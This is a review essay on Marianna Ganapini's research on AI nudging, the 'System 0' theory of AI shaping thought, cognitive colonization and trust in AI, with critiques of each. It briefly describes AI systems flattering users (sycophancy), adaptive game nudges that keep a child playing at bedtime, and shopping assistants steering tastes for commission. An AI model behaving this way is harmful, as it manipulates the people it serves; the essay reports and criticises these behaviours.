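| High | The machine places the order, and she can see what it did | She decides on an amount, then sees the machine's figure and may change hers (System 2) |

Ganapini and her co-authors chose this arrangement to produce good decisions while keeping people in control and improving their skills. A business that cared most about speed could fill in the table differently. The authors would not let the machine decide alone when a decision is very risky.

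The System 1 nudge is the hardest part to defend because it relies on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, which Ganapini and her co-authors call a bias. They respond that they use this nudge only when the machine is highly confident and people have done significantly worse, so the machine's advice is probably right. They add that people may learn more from seeing what the machine does, and can always decide differently.

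But this reply does not match the paper's table, which assigns the System 1 nudge to medium confidence and lets the machine decide alone when its confidence is high. The strawberry manager would therefore get the most one-sided advice when the machine was only fairly confident in it.

The manager's freedom to refuse is also worth less than it sounds, because the nudge works by making refusal unlikely. The argument about learning is doubtful too, because a manager who always sees the machine's figure first gets little practice in working out her own, and she is the one with the worse record. Ganapini warned about much the same loss of skill in her 2025 foreword for the Montreal institute. Asking the manager for her own figure first would avoid most of these problems and take only a little longer. The System 1 nudge makes more sense when there is no time to do so.

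Neither the 2023 paper nor either of the 2025 articles on SOFAI reports a user study of FASCAI. The authors say they still need to find out whether advice from a machine has a significant anchoring effect, whether people accept such nudges, and whether a person and machine together decide better than either alone. They plan to measure learning by testing people without the machine before and after they use the system, and to assess whether people keep their agency by checking how often they depart from its advice. The second measure needs care because someone may follow good advice after thinking it through, or reject it without thinking.

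### Auditing AI nudges aimed at children

The FASCAI paper warns that machine nudges aimed at children need extreme care. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (Ganapini and Panai, 2023) considers this problem in social media and video games. Enrico Panai also worked with Ganapini on the AI Risk Compass, which the Notre Dame–IBM lab funded.

An ordinary nudge is static. In some countries, for example, people are organ donors unless they opt out, and far more people there consent to donate. Someone chose that default, it is the same for everybody, and its effect is fairly predictable. An AI nudge adapts to each user's behaviour. The system may select and order nudges from a catalogue that designers wrote, or generate new ones from patterns in its data. A game designed to keep people playing might start showing one child offers just before bedtime because that keeps the child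 playing longest, even though no designer chose that timing.

An auditor therefore cannot rely on what the designers intended. The framework has twenty groups of questions about the company, the system, its young users and the nudges. Some cover whether the company has a catalogue of approved nudges, whether the system creates new ones for individual children, and whether anyone has looked for unintended ones. The auditor would also check that profiling is off by default, that nudges do not lead children to weaken their privacy settings, and that something on the screen shows when a nudge is under way. Other questions cover the company's ethics committee, which should include parents, teachers or young people as well as experts, and how it detects and responds to unusual behaviour. The auditor would gather evidence from documents and computer logs, and by trying out the product.

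Adults can often resist a nudge if they want to, but children and teenagers find this harder because they have less self-control and may not have settled values. They may also misunderstand what they see. Ganapini and Panai imagine a girl whose feed steers her towards influencers with a stereotyped image of femininity, which she takes as a standard she has to meet. In a summary of the framework, Ganapini (2023) explains that several low risks can combine into a high one, for instance when a persuasive system operates on a platform that has young users and that nobody can fully monitor.

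Age is only a rough guide to who needs protection. One of the framework's examples of harm is a 19-year-old who spent $17,000 on in-game purchases. Treating all minors alike would not work well either. Among other measures, Ganapini and Panai suggest notifying parents when AI nudges are active on a child's phone, and they want these notifications to depend on the child's age. Notification seems right for an eight-year-old but intrusive for a seventeen-year-old. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, goes further in *13 nudge techniques*, part of a code for children's services that the framework cites. It recommends clear rules and more parental support for younger children, and more neutral prompts that require thought for older ones.

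The framework's stated goal is to keep nudging morally neutral, yet it encourages nudges that serve a child's best interests, which is not a neutral aim. Ganapini and Panai also ask companies to identify users' ages, language abilities and membership of protected groups, although collecting more data about children is one of the risks the framework is meant to reduce. They acknowledge this conflict and want an ethics committee and strict data controls to manage it. They also say the framework still needs testing in practice. It does not yet give an auditor a way to score answers to its questions or decide whether a company has passed.

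## System 0, and Ganapini's views on trust and control

Ganapini's work on nudging is mostly about how AI systems present choices and advice to people. The System 0 proposal, which she has developed with Massimo Chiriatti, Enrico Panai, Giuseppe Riva and others, is about an earlier stage, when AI shapes what is available for people to think about. Chiriatti introduced the term in 2021.

### From a hidden layer to an extension of the mind

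Riva, a psychologist in Milan, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that his interest began when he and a colleague were looking for dinner in Los Angeles. Both opened Google Maps and saw very different restaurants, because the app had tailored each map to its user's past behaviour. Each could still choose by instinct or careful comparison, but only from a list the app had already narrowed.

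Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) argued in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, a comment in Nature Human Behaviour, that data-driven AI tools together form "a distinct psychological system". They chose the number 0 because this system lies beneath Systems 1 and 2 and prepares the material for both. System 0 emerges from a person's interactions with all the AI tools they use, not from any single app.

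Suppose, for example, that you search Google for ways to treat a sore knee and it puts an AI Overview, a generated summary, above the links. Before you read it, the AI has already selected the sources and the treatments to mention, and put the treatments in order. You might go with the first one that sounds right (System 1) or weigh rest against exercise (System 2). But if the summary left out physiotherapy, you may never consider it.

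The 2024 comment placed System 0 outside the individual mind. In *System 0*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) argued that AI can become an extension of the mind. They built on a 1998 proposal by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if the person relies on it as others rely on their brains. Their conditions for such an extension come from the philosopher Richard Heersmink. The tool must be reliable, transparent, trusted by its user and tailored to them, and it must enhance and transform what the user's mind can do.

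The trust condition requires only that people trust the tool, whether or not it deserves their trust. The transparency condition mainly requires that the tool be easy to use and its output easy to understand, so an AI system can meet it even if nobody can tell why it gave a particular answer.

The 2025 paper also warns that AI can narrow people's thinking by amplifying their biases and through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It makes seven recommendations:

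- Give people support that makes them progressively more independent.
- Divide work between people and AI according to what each does better.
- Have AI challenge its users, to counter sycophancy.
- Make sure that users understand and can direct AI's influence on them.
- Use AI to spread expert knowledge beyond specialists.
- Attend to the emotional side of mental work.
- Manage how the relationship between a person and an AI system changes over time.

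Companies have little commercial reason to act on the third, since an assistant that argues back is less pleasant to use.

### *Before You Think*

*Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the proposal. In a full case of System 0, the AI learns from a person's behaviour and keeps adapting to it, the person relies on the AI so habitually that its outputs feel like their own thoughts, and the AI determines what information deserves their attention. Existing tools fit this description to different degrees, and much AI does not yet qualify. A person's System 0 includes only the information they can reach and use, not every computation on Google's servers.

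Ganapini and her co-authors support this with research on familiar tools. People who habitually navigate by GPS get disoriented without it and become worse at finding their own way. They accept that ordinary tools can make people dependent too. They argue that what matters is that drivers experience the app's route as their own judgement of the best way to go, but they cite no study for this.

They also cite the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", in which people do not feel that AI-generated text is theirs but still declare themselves its authors. Ganapini and her colleagues count this as direct evidence of System 0, though it seems to be evidence against it, because people who feel that the text is not theirs have not mistaken the AI's words for their own.

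### The dispute with System 3

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also add AI to Kahneman's two systems. Their System 3 is reasoning that algorithms do outside the brain. People can use it to support their own reasoning or adopt its answers with little or no checking, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". They note that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better at the task.

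They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others.

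In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it was wrong. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence by 12 percentage points, although about half its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and telling them after each question whether they were right raised the rate at which they rejected bad advice from 20 to 42 per cent.

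Ganapini and colleagues praise the experiments but think cognitive surrender is a new name for what philosophers already call epistemic deference, as when patients accept a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would have had much the same effect. This is plausible, but Shaw and Nave did not include a human adviser, so their experiments cannot settle it.

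They also object that System 3 is built around people consulting AI, whereas AI increasingly ranks and filters information before anyone asks it anything. This is fair to the experiments, in which participants had to choose to use the chatbot, but less fair to the theory, which includes an "autopilot" route where people adopt an AI's output without any thinking of their own. Ganapini's example of AI Overviews also involves consulting AI, because the summary appears only after someone searches. A personalised news feed would have suited her argument better.

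Another objection is that the theory contradicts itself, because people surrender to something outside themselves, so an AI they surrender to cannot be a system of their own mind. But Shaw and Nave place System 3 outside the brain and call it a "co-agent", so the objection is largely to the word "system".

*Before You Think* also misstates what Shaw and Nave's rival theory predicts. Ganapini and her co-authors say it implies that people know they are deferring to AI and that surrender ends with the consultation. But Shaw and Nave write that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own, and that repeated exposure can change their intuitions. This matters because Ganapini and her co-authors use unnoticed and lasting effects to argue that System 0 explains more.

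### The dispute with Thinkframes

Francesco Branda describes the Thinkframe as a scaffold for collective thinking that combines the outputs of several AI systems with people's behaviour and shared knowledge, and so guides what they notice and how they interpret it. Social networks and collaborative platforms are examples. Guido Cassinadri, who develops the idea, treats Thinkframes as environments that influence people's minds without being part of them. Both worry that people who share such an environment will come to interpret the world in the same way.

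The concept also has a hopeful side. In *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, Bianchini (2026) explains that many people together are more likely to check the flow of information critically than one person alone with an AI system. But he thinks Branda has not made clear what AI contributes, or how a Thinkframe differs from other cases in which people and tools think together, such as a crew navigating a ship. He finds System 0 somewhat clearer about the role of AI, but still in need of refinement.

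Ganapini and colleagues agree that the collective effects are important, but they object that people mostly share an environment, while AI adapts to each user and can become part of how that person thinks. They explain the collective effects as the sum of many individual ones. In one study, people who used generative AI for creative tasks produced work that was more polished but also more alike. Ganapini attributes the similarity to each person's AI having similar training and goals.

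Branda and Cassinadri can explain the same result by saying that everyone worked in the same environment shaped by AI. Personalisation doesn't settle the matter either, because a feed tailored to one person can still be part of that person's surroundings.

### Cognitive colonization

The most original idea in *Before You Think* is cognitive colonization, in which goals that other people designed become part of how a person thinks. It requires that the person rely on the AI habitually, as an extension of the mind, and has four marks:

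- Someone else has set the goals that shape the AI's outputs.
- The person adopts the resulting judgements and habits as their own, and keeps them when the AI is absent.
- The person cannot see this influence while using the AI.
- On reflection, the person would reject what the AI produces.

Suppose your shopping assistant earns commission on one brand of running shoes and always shows it first. After a year you think of it as your favourite brand, even when you shop without the assistant, and you would be annoyed to learn why. A notebook could not do this, because it has no goals and does not adapt to keep you reading. Ganapini and her colleagues also distinguish colonization from deference and manipulation, where the influence comes from outside and a person can, at least in principle, refuse it.

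This leaves them to explain how AI can threaten us if it is part of us, a problem like the one they found in Shaw and Nave's theory. They answer that parts of our own minds already work against us. For example, a person's unconscious prejudice is still theirs even if they would reject it on reflection. System 0 differs from these parts because it is not "native". It runs outside the brain and joins an existing mind. They compare it to a naturalised citizen, who is fully a citizen but became one by a different route.

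The first part of this answer is convincing, but the second is less so, because we can't infer whose interests a process serves from where it runs. A prejudice learned from propaganda is in the brain, and therefore native, even though others put it there for their own purposes. The same is true of your taste in running shoes once it no longer depends on the assistant. So the lasting effects that colonization requires are native by the paper's own definition.

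The experimental evidence has a similar weakness. In one study, participants made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI system, and repeated its bias when they later worked without it. Ganapini and her co-authors regard this as a direct test of colonization. It does show that the AI's influence continued after people stopped using it, but students can also keep a bias they picked up from a teacher, and nobody concludes that the teacher is part of their minds. Another study found that interacting with biased AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did, often without their realising how much. This is better evidence that AI's influence is unusual, but it doesn't show that AI is part of the mind either.

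Ganapini and her colleagues acknowledge that colonization is still a theoretical construct and that experiments have not isolated it. They conclude that neither more careful users nor a better information environment would be enough on its own to deal with it, but they do not say what would be enough.

### Psychological system or metaphor?

Several researchers who spoke to Communications of the ACM doubted that AI belongs alongside Systems 1 and 2. The psychologist and computer scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger suggested asking what would happen if we took it away. Without System 2, he argued, people would have fundamentally different minds, and losing notebooks and other writing tools would also change us deeply. He was not sure the same is true of AI, since people who do not use ChatGPT do not seem fundamentally different from those who do.

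Tyler Brooke-Wilson, a philosopher at Yale, preferred the name "System Beta" because AI operates outside human cognition. He added that the idea of the extended mind has had little effect on how cognitive scientists work. Elizabeth Churchill, who works on human–computer interaction, was more enthusiastic. She compared System 0 to hunger or pain, which can affect a decision before a person starts to think about it.

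Ganapini and her co-authors do not reply to Jara-Ettinger by name, but the GPS research is a partial answer to his test. Riva has proposed experiments that interrupt people's access to AI to see how far they depend on it. These would measure dependence well, but dependence alone would not show that AI is a psychological system, since people also struggle without their glasses, which few would call a psychological system.

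Jara-Ettinger also said that with every new technology people have worried about losing the ability to think critically, and that "it hasn't quite happened". *Before You Think* answers a similar objection about newspapers and television by arguing that they give everyone much the same material and their influence is fairly visible, whereas AI adapts to each person and its influence is harder to notice. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on past false alarms, but it does not show that the alarm about AI is justified.

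It is also unclear what System 0 consists of. The 2024 comment calls it an artificial layer beneath human thinking. In *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), Riva describes it as a partnership of person and technology. But a partnership would include the person's own Systems 1 and 2, so it could hardly come before them. The label isn't settled. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) uses "System 0" for bodily processes that precede thought, and "System 3" for collective intelligence.

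*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, calls System 0 a useful way to understand AI's influence but says that it still awaits direct empirical validation, which seems right. The practical worry does not depend on that validation, since a search summary about your knee can keep physiotherapy from your attention whether or not the summary is part of your mind. Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics*, distinguish more finely between AI that becomes part of a person's thinking, AI that complements it and AI that replaces it. The knee summary looks more like a replacement, because it chooses for you.

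### What users and organisations should do

In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Ganapini, Lirio and Pedeferri (2023) argued in *Is ChatGPT for everyone?* that it did not inherently deserve "epistemic trust", or trust as a source of knowledge. It sounded authoritative, but users could not tell whether it was reliable or what goals it served. They compared asking it a question to asking an alien who has just landed on Earth for the nearest metro station. They said students could use it to gather their thoughts or find the right words, but should check anything it presented as fact.

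Some of the column is out of date, including the claim that chatbots cannot do research or build arguments. The warning about fluent answers has held up better, since participants in Shaw and Nave's study made mistakes by following a chatbot's confident but wrong answers.

The column also said that many fears about plagiarism and passive students were misdirected, and likened them to earlier alarm about Google and Wikipedia. This is close to Jara-Ettinger's point. Ganapini has since become more worried about what people lose when they rely on AI, as her 2025 foreword and *Before You Think* show. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) reports a discussion of System 0 whose participants combined the two concerns. They thought people need the skill to decide when to trust AI, but that it is hard to keep scrutinising its answers.

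In her 2024 interview with Pondering AI, Ganapini disagreed with people who think that only humans can be trusted, and defended the idea of trusting AI. She relies on her robot vacuum cleaner, but she trusts her dog, and feels let down when the dog does something it shouldn't. She places AI somewhere between the vacuum cleaner and a friend. She argued that we can reasonably expect an AI system not to discriminate, but that if it does, the people who designed or released it are at fault, much as an owner is responsible for a dog that bites.

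This is compatible with the 2023 column. A person can hold an AI system to a standard without believing what it says, just as they can expect a newspaper to be accurate and still check its claims.

She considered legal compliance, protecting their reputation and wanting to do right all valid motives for companies to take up ethics, provided the effort was genuine. But she did not think legal rules were enough. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques, for example, but manipulation is hard to prove when nudges adapt to each user. She wanted companies to ask what they do not know about their systems and the people who use them, because "the lack of knowledge is where the moral responsibility is". Testers who attack a language model to expose its faults may still miss that some users will misread a harmless answer.

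The AI Risk Compass measures such gaps in knowledge and control. Ganapini illustrated them with video games. As a child she played a coin-operated game that ended when she lost. A child playing online today can stay for hours and meet strangers, some of whom may be adults. The online game may teach the child more, but far more can go wrong. She recommends adding limits and warnings until a system is less likely to do something unforeseen, a goal she and Panai call "moral inertia". She admits that this does not make the system good, since a child who gets a warning after five hours of play has still played that long.

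She was less sure how much protection adults need. She said that a system that nudges someone to go to the gym may be harmless, while one that encourages them to eat badly may not be, and that regulators cannot control every influence on people's choices. But she suggested telling people when a system is nudging them. If her later account of colonization is right, these notices would make the influence easier to see but would not undo habits and preferences that people already regard as their own.
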